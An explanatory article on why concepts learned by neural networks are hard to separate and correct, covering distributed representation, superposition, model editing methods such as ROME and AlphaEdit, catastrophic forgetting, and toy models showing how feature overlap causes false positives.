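# Why the concepts a neural network learns are hard to separate and correct

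## How a neural network stores the concepts it learns

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Given enough labelled photographs, it can learn to recognize the ones that contain a dog, even though nobody has written a rule for what a dog looks like. The same network usually learns many other concepts too. A concept is any property a person can name, such as "contains a dog" or "mentions a city". The network stores all its concepts in one set of numbers, called its weights, and how separate they are there affects how easily someone can later check or remove one of them.

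### Neurons, training and detection

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds another number called the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. On the input (1, 0.5) the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. On (0, 1) the sum is −1.5, so it outputs 0. The bias determines how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be before the output rises above 0. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the bend at zero is needed because a network of purely linear units would remain a linear model however many units it had.

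A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons turns each photograph into a list of 1,000 activations, which researchers treat as a vector, an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

Training begins with small random weights. The network processes an example, and the training program computes an error, such as the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. The program then works backwards from the output to calculate, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. The common version, stochastic gradient descent, picks an example at random for each step, as *Build Your Own Neural Network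 From Scratch* (2026) describes. In practice, each step often uses a small batch of examples.

Suppose the neuron above should have output 0 for (1, 0.5). One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, changes its weights to 1.8 and −1.1 and its bias to −0.7, which lowers the output from 1 to 0.55. The step also lowers the output for (1, 0) from 1.5 to 1.1, even though that input wasn't used in the update. Both outputs depend on the first weight and the bias, so correcting one changes the other.

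Each training step in a large model updates millions or billions of weights, according to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, an explainer from the AI company Anthropic. But a single example doesn't necessarily adjust all of them. When a ReLU neuron's sum is negative, its output stays at zero despite small changes to its weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, for a single neuron, only the examples that activate it contribute to its update. A dog photograph therefore alters the neurons it activates, which photographs of cats and cars may or may not activate too.

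A detector turns a network's output into a yes or a no by comparing a score with a threshold. If the dog score is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector reports a dog. It can report a dog that is absent (a false positive) or fail to report one that is present (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a score that better separates dogs from everything else.

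### Local and distributed representation

In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. No single place in the network holds a given memory, because every connection helps to store many patterns. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) argued for this scheme over the simplest one, a local representation, in which each concept has its own unit, so that one neuron stands for dogs and another for cars.

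They claimed several benefits. A network of this kind can recall an item from a partial description, even a partly wrong one, because the units that the description activates then activate the rest of the pattern. It can learn a new concept without a spare unit by changing many connections very slightly. It also uses its units efficiently. If each unit responds to a broad range of inputs, the combination of active units can identify an input far more precisely than any single unit could. They calculated that, for a feature that varies along six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's range makes the code 32 times as accurate with no extra units. Broadening the range helps only when few features are present at a time.

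The benefit most relevant to correction is automatic generalisation. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the effects of the chimpanzee pattern, and because the gorilla pattern is similar, the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. Such spillover is usually useful, but between unrelated items it is a fault called interference. A designer can prevent interference altogether by assigning patterns at right angles to each other (orthogonal patterns), but this also prevents generalisation. The spillover can also be corrected, at least in principle. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it comes to link liking onions only to the part of the pattern that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes.

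Hinton and colleagues calculated how often false positives occur when words share units in an idealised network that maps written words to their meanings. Each middle unit responds to a set of *w* words and sends a signal to every element of meaning that any of those words has. A word activates *u* middle units, and an element of meaning turns on only if all *u* of them support it. The correct elements always turn on. A wrong one turns on with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ, where *p* is the share of words that have that element in their meaning. With one word per unit, this probability is zero. With five active units and *p* = 0.2, it is about 7% for five words per unit and 49% for ten. If only one word in a hundred has the element, the probability for five words per unit falls to about one in ten million, so sharing causes far more errors for common elements than for rare ones. The calculation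 leaves out fine-tuning of the weights, which would lower the error rates.

They also trained a small network of this sort on 20 words, with 20 middle units, until it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a single middle unit slightly raised the error rate for several words instead of deleting one word. The network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it gave the exact meaning of another word. They then added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also recovered substantially. It is therefore hard to delete a single word from such a network, because the damage spreads to other words and retraining on those words can restore the deleted one.

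Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) separates two meanings of "distributed". To represent four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one per coloured shape. A second code treats each colour and each shape as a feature with its own neuron, so it needs only eight, and a green square activates two of them. Olah calls this composition. A third code treats each coloured shape as a separate feature and gives it its own on-off pattern over four neurons. This fits sixteen features into four neurons, but no neuron means anything by itself, and a weighted sum of the activations cannot pick out most colours or shapes. Both the second and third codes count as distributed, but a person could remove "green" from the second by silencing one neuron.

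### Feature directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Current research describes the concepts a network learns in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it may not match any concept a person would name. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three versions and tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular.

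The working assumption is that features correspond to directions. When a feature is present, the layer's activation vector moves along that feature's direction, and it moves further the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their movements add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. A feature's direction may lie along the axis of a single neuron, in which case that neuron detects the feature, or it may involve many neurons.

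A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these almost perpendicular directions for features, but the reading of each feature then picks up a little of the others (interference again). When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several of them.

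Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. A network with two neurons can have the first without the second. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents dogs and (0, 1) represents cars, so that each neuron responds to one concept. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, dogs become (0.71, 0.71) and cars become (−0.71, 0.71), assuming activations can be negative. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are still at right angles. The dog feature can therefore be read by adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71. An input with dog strength 1 and car strength 3 gives activations of about −1.41 and 2.83, and the dog reading is 1, apart from rounding, as it would be with no car. There is no superposition, because the two features have two dimensions and their directions don't overlap.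 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this rotation to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas overlap between directions does not.

The difference affects whether one concept can be removed without disturbing another. In the rotated code, subtracting the dog direction removes dogs and leaves the car reading unchanged, even though switching off either neuron would damage both concepts. If a third feature is added to the same two neurons, at least one pair of directions must overlap, so removing one feature of the pair disturbs the reading of the other. An engineer can't tell which of these situations holds just from finding a polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much from rotation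 or other causes. The amount of mixing is also disputed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Reading and changing a language model

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this stream as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers between them contain the units that people call a language model's neurons.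 An MLP neuron reads from the stream and adds back one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In many current models, the neuron computes its activation by passing one weighted sum through a smooth variant of ReLU and multiplying the result by a second weighted sum, so the activation can be negative.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes the stream an obvious place to look for superposition. The stream's axes have no special meaning, because rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream, and they have several tools for finding them.

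A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that someone trains on labelled activations to read one named concept. It outputs a score, and adding a threshold turns it into a detector. A probe's success shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network has a separate feature for the concept. In the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, a linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, though Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights.

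Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the concept beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions. The training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers then label each direction after inspecting what activates it. The directions are estimates of the network's features, and the method can split one feature into several.

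Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a direction to its activations or removing one, without changing its weights. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts a well-known demonstration in which Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at an artificially high level in its model Claude. Steering is a stronger test than probing because if adding a direction changes the output, that direction has some influence on what the model does.

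### Three claims about shared storage

People who worry about storing many concepts in the same weights often claim that a network trained to recognise a concept also encodes the concept's absence, and that its representation of the concept overlaps with those of other concepts. Training gives some reason to expect the network to encode absence, since a dog detector learns from photographs both with and without dogs. But the network might represent absence only as a low value along the direction that represents dogs, and the directions for different concepts don't have to overlap if there are dimensions to spare.

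In the idealised network of 1986, overlap makes false positives more likely. The increase ranges from negligible to severe, depending on how common the features are and how many words share a unit. A trained network can adjust its weights and thresholds to suppress these errors, but the formula for the idealised network doesn't predict how well this works.

The most consequential of the three claims is that nobody can remove a single bad behaviour from a network without damaging other things it has learned. This would be false for a network that stored the behaviour along its own direction, at right angles to the rest, and plausible for one that stored it in superposition with useful skills. For each of the three claims, one can construct networks where it holds and networks where it fails, so the claims have to be tested by measuring networks produced by training.

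## Small networks taught one more fact, and language models whose facts are edited

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used a network trained on sixteen short sentences, small enough to check by hand, to argue that no part of such a network holds any single thing it has learned. If that is right, there is no part to remove when one of those things is wrong.

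### Sixteen sentences in four hidden units

The network has sixteen inputs, four hidden units (neurons between the inputs and the output) and one output, which makes 68 weights and five biases. Each sentence is encoded as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. For example, "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Cats have paws" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

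A single neuron couldn't have done this. The code for "legs" is the codes for "scales" and "fins" combined. Fish have scales but no legs, and dogs have legs but no scales, so switching on the "fins" inputs as well as the "scales" inputs has to change the answer from yes to no for fish and from no to yes for dogs. One weighted sum can't do both, so the hidden units must combine animal and property. With only four hidden units, each is likely to take part in many sentences.

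Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with an older kind of memory model, the semantic network, in which every stored sentence has its own node and a modeller can delete one node without affecting the rest. The trained network's memory is distributed, with no separate part for any sentence, so they concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur contributed to a particular answer. Everyday talk about belief assumes that such questions do make sense. It also assumes that a person can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues therefore argued that if human memory works like their network, there are no beliefs in the everyday sense. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way.

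Ramsey and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new fact. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second network learned all seventeen sentences together instead of learning the new one after the other sixteen. Two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences from different random starting weights would usually differ in many places too, and the researchers didn't make that comparison.

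### What the replies leave standing

Ramsey and colleagues considered an objection to their own argument. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the addressing scheme can erase that sentence and no other. A trained network might contain a similar hidden code. They conceded that they couldn't rule this out and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely. Much of the later search for feature directions amounts to looking for a code of this kind.

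Another suggestion was to identify a belief with the pattern of activation that its sentence produces in the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" is 21, 75, 73 and 12 (evidently percentages). Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people keep beliefs for years without using them. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but the tendencies for different sentences depend on the same weights, and they saw no way to say that one tendency was active while another was not.

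The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without the belief. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates the idea with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. The person wouldn't have called without the belief about the crash, but still would have without the belief that cats have fur. Stich objects that people often have other reasons that would have been enough. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the morning train isn't running, but without that belief he would have inferred it from the fact that the hotel is closed. Clark's test wouldn't count the train belief as a cause, even though it led Clouseau to his conclusion. Applying the test to a network raises an earlier difficulty, because someone has to decide which set of weights counts as the same network minus one belief, and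 a great many sets could qualify.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected the inference that a state has no causal role if no separate part of the network stores it, because a state spread over many weights can still cause things. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even though the complex structure that realises the gene may form no natural unit in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, gave a concrete counterexample to the inference, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network where a single representation can be added or deleted. Defenders of the inference replied that the parts of this model that act separately aren't truly distributed, so the disagreement is partly over what "distributed" means.

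The original argument also included the claim that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Paul Smolensky contested this in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*. One way to argue against the claim is to treat the 73 weights and biases as the coordinates of a point. The points at which "Dogs have fur" produces an output above 0.9 form a region, and a network stores the sentence if its point lies inside. The trained network's point lies where sixteen such regions overlap. Making the network forget only one sentence requires moving its point out of that sentence's region while keeping it in the other fifteen.

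One extra hidden unit makes this easy. The unit is a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 from each of the eight inputs that are on for "Dogs have fur", a weight of −1 from each of the other eight, and a bias of −7. Its sum is 8 − 7 = 1 for "Dogs have fur" and 0 or less for any other sentence, so the neuron is active only for that sentence. A large negative weight from this neuron to the output makes the network reject "Dogs have fur" without changing any other answer.

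So a fact can be corrected precisely even if it has no location of its own. The 1990 argument is right only that nobody can find the fact by looking for the part that holds it. The patch blocks the answer without finding the fact, and cutting the new connection brings the old answer back. The patch also relies on the sentence having exactly one code, whereas a language model's input can express the same fact in countless wordings.

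### Learning the twos and losing the ones

Ordinary training on new facts can make a network lose old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a network on the seventeen single-digit addition problems that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Once it had learned them, they trained it only on the seventeen that involve a two. It learned the twos readily, but its answers to the ones went badly wrong almost at once. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, got worse at first.

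Correcting one output can damage another even in a single neuron with two weights, no bias and no ReLU. If the weights are (1, 0), the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give outputs of 1 and 0.6. The first is right, but the second should be 0. The smallest weight change that corrects it is parallel to the second input, because any perpendicular component would leave that output unchanged. This change, (−0.36, −0.48), makes the weights (0.64, −0.48) and the second output 0. But the first output drops from 1 to 0.64. The drop of 0.36 is the size of the correction (0.6) multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs (also 0.6).

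This loss was avoidable, because the weights (1, −0.75) give the required outputs of 1 and 0. Reaching these weights takes a slightly larger change, 0.75 in length instead of 0.6, but that change is at right angles to the first input, so it leaves the first output unchanged. The correction missed this solution because it was calculated without using the first fact.

Rehearsal also reaches that solution. If the trainer restores the first output to 1, corrects the second again and keeps alternating, the first output after each correction is 0.64, then 0.87, then 0.95. Each round reduces the first output's error to 36% of its previous value, and the weights approach (1, −0.75). Mixing old examples into new training, which researchers call replay, works on the same principle.

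A third fact might be that the input (0, 1) must give 0. The first fact fixes the first weight at 1 and the third fixes the second weight at 0, so the output for (0.6, 0.8) must be 0.6. No method of correction can help, because two weights can't fit all three facts. An old answer that gets worse when a new one improves can therefore have two different causes.

### Editing a fact in a language model

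The first well-known methods for editing single facts in language models took some account of what else was stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. It can make a model complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The method changes one weight matrix, W, in an MLP layer near the middle of the model. This matrix takes the activations of the layer's neurons, called the key, and produces the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, called the value. ROME records the key *k* that the name "Eiffel Tower" produces and searches for a value *t* that leads the model to the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that *k* yields *t*:

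new W = W + (*t* − W*k*)(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*)

Here C is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together, estimated from a large sample of text. For another fact with key *q*, the edit shifts the value by (*t* − W*k*) times *q*ᵀC⁻¹*k* / *k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*. If that fraction is zero, the edit doesn't change the other fact.

C steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. In the two-input example, suppose C has 1 for the first axis, 0.01 for the second, and 0 elsewhere, meaning that stored inputs lie almost entirely along the first axis. The same formula then corrects the second output to 0 and lowers the first only to 0.994, whereas the smallest change lowers it to 0.64.

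*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEMIT, which solves for many new facts together and spreads the change over several layers. The method inserted thousands of facts in one batch. But people who maintain a model tend to discover errors one after another. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly and found that the models lost earlier edits and general skills, slowly at first and then abruptly. Sometimes a single ROME edit wrecked a model. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the sudden collapses to irregularities in ROME's implementation. After the researchers fixed the code, they no longer saw these collapses over long runs of edits.

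In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) offered a deeper explanation for the failures. They extended the editing formula from one edit to a long sequence and found that each edit adds an interference term much like the fraction above. These terms vanish only if the keys of different facts don't overlap once C is taken into account. In the models they examined, the keys of unrelated facts did overlap, usually very little but occasionally a lot. They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

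The measured overlap between pairs of facts doesn't show that damage is unavoidable. The two inputs in the small example also overlap, yet they can be corrected without damage. A matrix that reads 16,000 neurons can produce exactly the right value for 16,000 different keys, however much they overlap, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. Overlap does guarantee damage if the correction formula ignores some of the stored keys or balances them only on average. To show that damage is unavoidable, one would need to show that the model has run out of room, which may well be true because one layer has to handle far more than 16,000 situations.

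*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this more hopeful reading. Its method restricts every change to directions that the keys of preserved knowledge barely use. In the two-input example, this would give (1, −0.75) directly. In a real model, ordinary text uses nearly every direction a little, so the method has to treat the least-used ones as free. Over thousands of successive edits, it preserved both the edits and the models' general language skills much better than ROME or MEMIT did.

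Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual tests overstated how well editing works in normal use, because they gave the model the earlier words of the correct answer while checking the later ones. When models had to produce whole answers unaided, the success rate for single edits was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported before. Under these conditions, the methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits. Many edits counted as successes in earlier work had therefore not really taught the model the new fact, whether or not they harmed old ones.

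### Forgetting measured one feature at a time

These tests all measure a network's answers. Two studies from 2026 instead examined individual features inside a network as it learned something new, and both found that overlap only partly explained what happened to those features.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in the arrows that represent features, which can turn or shrink. If an arrow turns towards others, its reading picks up more interference. If it shrinks, which they call fading, the interference it already had becomes larger by comparison. They measure how cleanly a layer stores a feature by its allocated capacity, the fourth power of the arrow's length divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every arrow in the layer, itself included. For two arrows of length 1 with an overlap of 0.6, this is 1/(1 +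 0.36), or 0.74 each. If the first arrow shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.41 and the other's rises to 0.92, although the angle between them has not changed. An arrow can also move while staying clean, so that later layers read the feature from the wrong direction. Adjusting those layers can repair that.

They then worked out which features are at risk in a simplified network that adds up feature arrows and reads the total with one set of weights, *w*. Training on a new task moves the arrow of feature *i* along *w* by −η(Σⱼ γⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ − βᵢ), where η is the step size, γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features *i* and *j* in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature *i*'s activation and the correct answer. If a feature never occurs in the new data, its *s* and β are zero, so this update doesn't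 move its arrow, though weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, can still shrink it. The features at risk are the ones that occur in the new data but are useless there or count towards the opposite answer.

Masip and colleagues simulated five tasks in a row, with five readouts per task. Forgetting was worst when every feature was active in every task but each task depended on only a few features of its own. It was much milder when the tasks used separate features. Adding readouts made forgetting worse in the first case, and adding layers made it worse still. With more layers, there was some forgetting even when the tasks shared no features.

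Their derivation also covers a classifier that uses one set of outputs for all classes. Suppose the network has learned dogs and now trains on photographs of cars. Every car photograph is also an example whose "dog" output should be zero, which adds a second term to the update. This term pushes the features active in car photographs away from the dog readout. If cars and dogs share a feature, such as one for a grassy background, then learning that cars are not dogs weakens that feature's contribution to recognising dogs.

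For a more realistic test, they trained an image transformer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it on two classes at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair, and repeated the training with four random seeds. To follow features from one stage to the next, they used a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns one shared list of features for several versions of a model. They tracked the five features that mattered most for each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell as the network learned new ones, but overlap, measured without regard to length, stayed largely stable. The length of the arrows changed, mostly growing while the network was learning a task and shrinking afterwards.

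They checked this by building a new readout from the features' current directions, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only moved, this should have restored the lost accuracy. It did for the first task, which shares features with the second, but barely helped the others, so for most tasks the features had faded. In two earlier layers, however, the features gained capacity. The results also differed when one output layer served all ten classes, where overlap was higher. The readout test is evidence of fading, but Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary, and a crosscoder's features are only estimates of the network's own.

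Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used artificial features so that they did not have to estimate them. In the configurations they list, a fixed random network turns 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a second network passes these through a layer of nine or five dimensions and sorts them into 25 classes. The tasks arrive one by one, each with its own features, and training includes replay of old examples. Because the features are known, the experimenters can present each one alone and see which arrow it produces. The arrow's length is the feature's strength. They measured each feature's overlap with the others by adding up how far the other features' arrows extend along its own, and then fitted an equation that predicts how fast strength rises or falls.

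Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. Strong features suffered little from overlap, and it even seemed to help some of the strongest slightly. Rarer features overlapped more but also tended to have stronger representations, so more overlap didn't necessarily mean more forgetting. Overlapped features were most fragile soon after they first appeared in training. The details of the fitted equation varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects stayed the same. The overlap measure also rises when the other arrows merely get longer, so its gradual rise during training doesn't prove that the directions moved closer together. The study measured the strength of representations, which may not match the accuracy of answers.

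The formula of Masip and colleagues predicts that training won't harm features absent from the new data, yet Wasilewski and colleagues gave every task its own features and still saw old ones weaken. The results probably differ because the formula treats each arrow as something training can adjust by itself. In a network with several layers, the earlier weights that produce one arrow also produce others, so training can alter a feature that never appears in the new data. The simulated networks with added layers forgot even when tasks had no features in common, which supports this explanation. In a deep network, training can therefore harm even features at right angles to each other if it changes the weights they share.

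## Toy networks with more features than dimensions: how overlap produces false positives

Overlap between features can cause errors, including false positives, even when a network's weights are fixed. These errors are hard to study in trained language models because nobody has a complete list of the features those models use. Elhage and colleagues instead trained toy networks on artificial data, so they could choose the features and see how the network represented each one.

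### Five features in two dimensions

The input to a toy network is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A feature is off (0) with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list *x* into a shorter vector, W*x*, and then tries to rebuild the list from it:

output = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same directions to store features and to read them back. The vector *b* holds one bias per feature. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list, with each feature's error multiplied by a number called its importance. A network without room for every feature therefore has the lowest error when it keeps the important ones.

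In the best-known experiment, a network had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually on, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was off in 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. When each was off in 90% of inputs, it stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

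An antipodal pair depends on the ReLU to remove negative readings. Suppose "dog" has the direction 1 on a single axis and "car" has the direction −1. A dog alone puts the activation at 1, so the dog reading is 1 and the car reading is −1, which the ReLU changes to the correct value of 0. The pair fails only when both are present, because the activation is then 1 − 1 = 0 and both readings are 0, so it can cause misses but not false positives.

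Shi and colleagues calculate when storing such a pair gives a lower expected error than storing only one of the features. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, the pair's expected squared error is 2*p*², because both readings are wrong by 1 whenever both features are on. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of *p*, so the pair is better if *p* is below 1/2. If the network instead reports the average value *p* for the missing feature, the error falls to *p*(1 − *p*), and the pair is better only if *p* is below 1/3.

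Without the ReLU, the car reading of −1 would be an error every time a dog appeared. Elhage and colleagues found that linear versions of the network never stored more features than they had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network stored about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, again as antipodal pairs. Some features instead formed triangles or tetrahedra, which fit fewer features into each dimension than pairs, or pentagons, which fit more. The capacity measure that Masip and colleagues applied to forgetting is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for a feature in an antipodal pair and 2/5 for one in a pentagon.

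### Reading one feature while others are on

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features that are on, each multiplied by its strength. The network reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's own direction, *w*ᵢ. If all directions have length 1, the reading before the bias and the ReLU is

reading of *i* = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ), summed over the other features *j*

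The term *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ is the overlap between two features. For directions of length 1, it is the cosine of the angle between them. The sum is the interference. When a feature is on, it raises the readings of features that have a positive overlap with it, which can cause false positives, and lowers the readings of those that have a negative overlap, which can cause misses.

The pentagon's five features, A to E, are in order around the circle. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap of 0.309, and other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.809. When only A is on, at full strength, the reading is 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 removes the two small positive ones. The bias also reduces A's reading to 0.69, but longer directions can compensate. With directions of length 1.20 and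 a bias of −0.447, the reading is 1 for A and 0 for the other four.

When features vary in strength, the bias that removes false positives also makes the network miss weak features. With the same settings, the output for A is 0.28 when its true strength is 0.5, and 0 when its strength is below about 0.31. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias, a compromise between false positives and missed features.

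The bias doesn't help when two features that aren't neighbours are on together. Suppose A and C are both on at full strength, with directions of length 1 and no bias. B, which lies between them, is off but has a reading of 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.62, while A and C each have a reading of 1 − 0.809 = 0.19. B's reading is more than three times as high as theirs, so any threshold low enough to detect A and C also falsely detects B. With the longer directions and the bias, the reading is 0.45 for B and 0 for A and C.

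A better decoder might not help either. When A and C are both fully on, their directions add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along B. The network's two activations are therefore the same as when B alone is on at strength 0.62, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. If every feature were always fully on or fully off, a decoder could infer from the arrow's length that A and C were on.

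This error survives training because it is rare. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, exactly one feature is on in about 20% of inputs, and exactly two that aren't neighbours are on in about 1%. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, the share with such pairs more than triples, to 3.6%. Two neighbours don't cause the error, because each raises the other's reading to 1.31 and the three absent features read below zero.

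The pentagon is regular only if the features are equally common. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more common, the other directions moved away from that feature's direction, and they moved closer when it was made rarer. This fits Wasilewski and colleagues' finding that rarer features overlapped more.

### From five features to a million

Layers of language models have thousands of dimensions, so most overlaps can be tiny, but many tiny overlaps can add up. Suppose the features have random directions in *m* dimensions. The overlap between two features is as likely to be positive as negative, and its square averages 1/*m*. If *k* features are on at strength 1, the reading of an absent feature is the sum of *k* such overlaps. They partly cancel, so the sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of about √(*k*/*m*).

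With 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features, the standard deviation of an absent feature's reading is √0.02, or about 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and a normally distributed reading exceeds it with a probability of about 0.0002. If the layer stores 10,000 features, each input produces about 2 false positives. If it stores a million, each input produces about 200 false positives alongside the 20 features that are present, so about nine in ten detections are wrong.

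The same calculation gives the results of having more features on and of using a higher threshold, always with 1,000 dimensions:

| Features on | Threshold | False positives per input, 10,000 stored | False positives per input, a million stored | Share of present features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 130 | 13,000 | 1.2% |
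| 50 | 0.7 | 9 | 900 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 570 | 57,000 | 5.6% |

With 20 features on, a threshold of 0.7 nearly eliminates false positives with a modest increase in misses, but with 50 on, no threshold works well for a layer that stores a million features. The number of features on at once matters more than the number stored. Storing 100 times as many features produces 100 times as many false positives, while going from 20 to 50 features on produces about 60 times as many.

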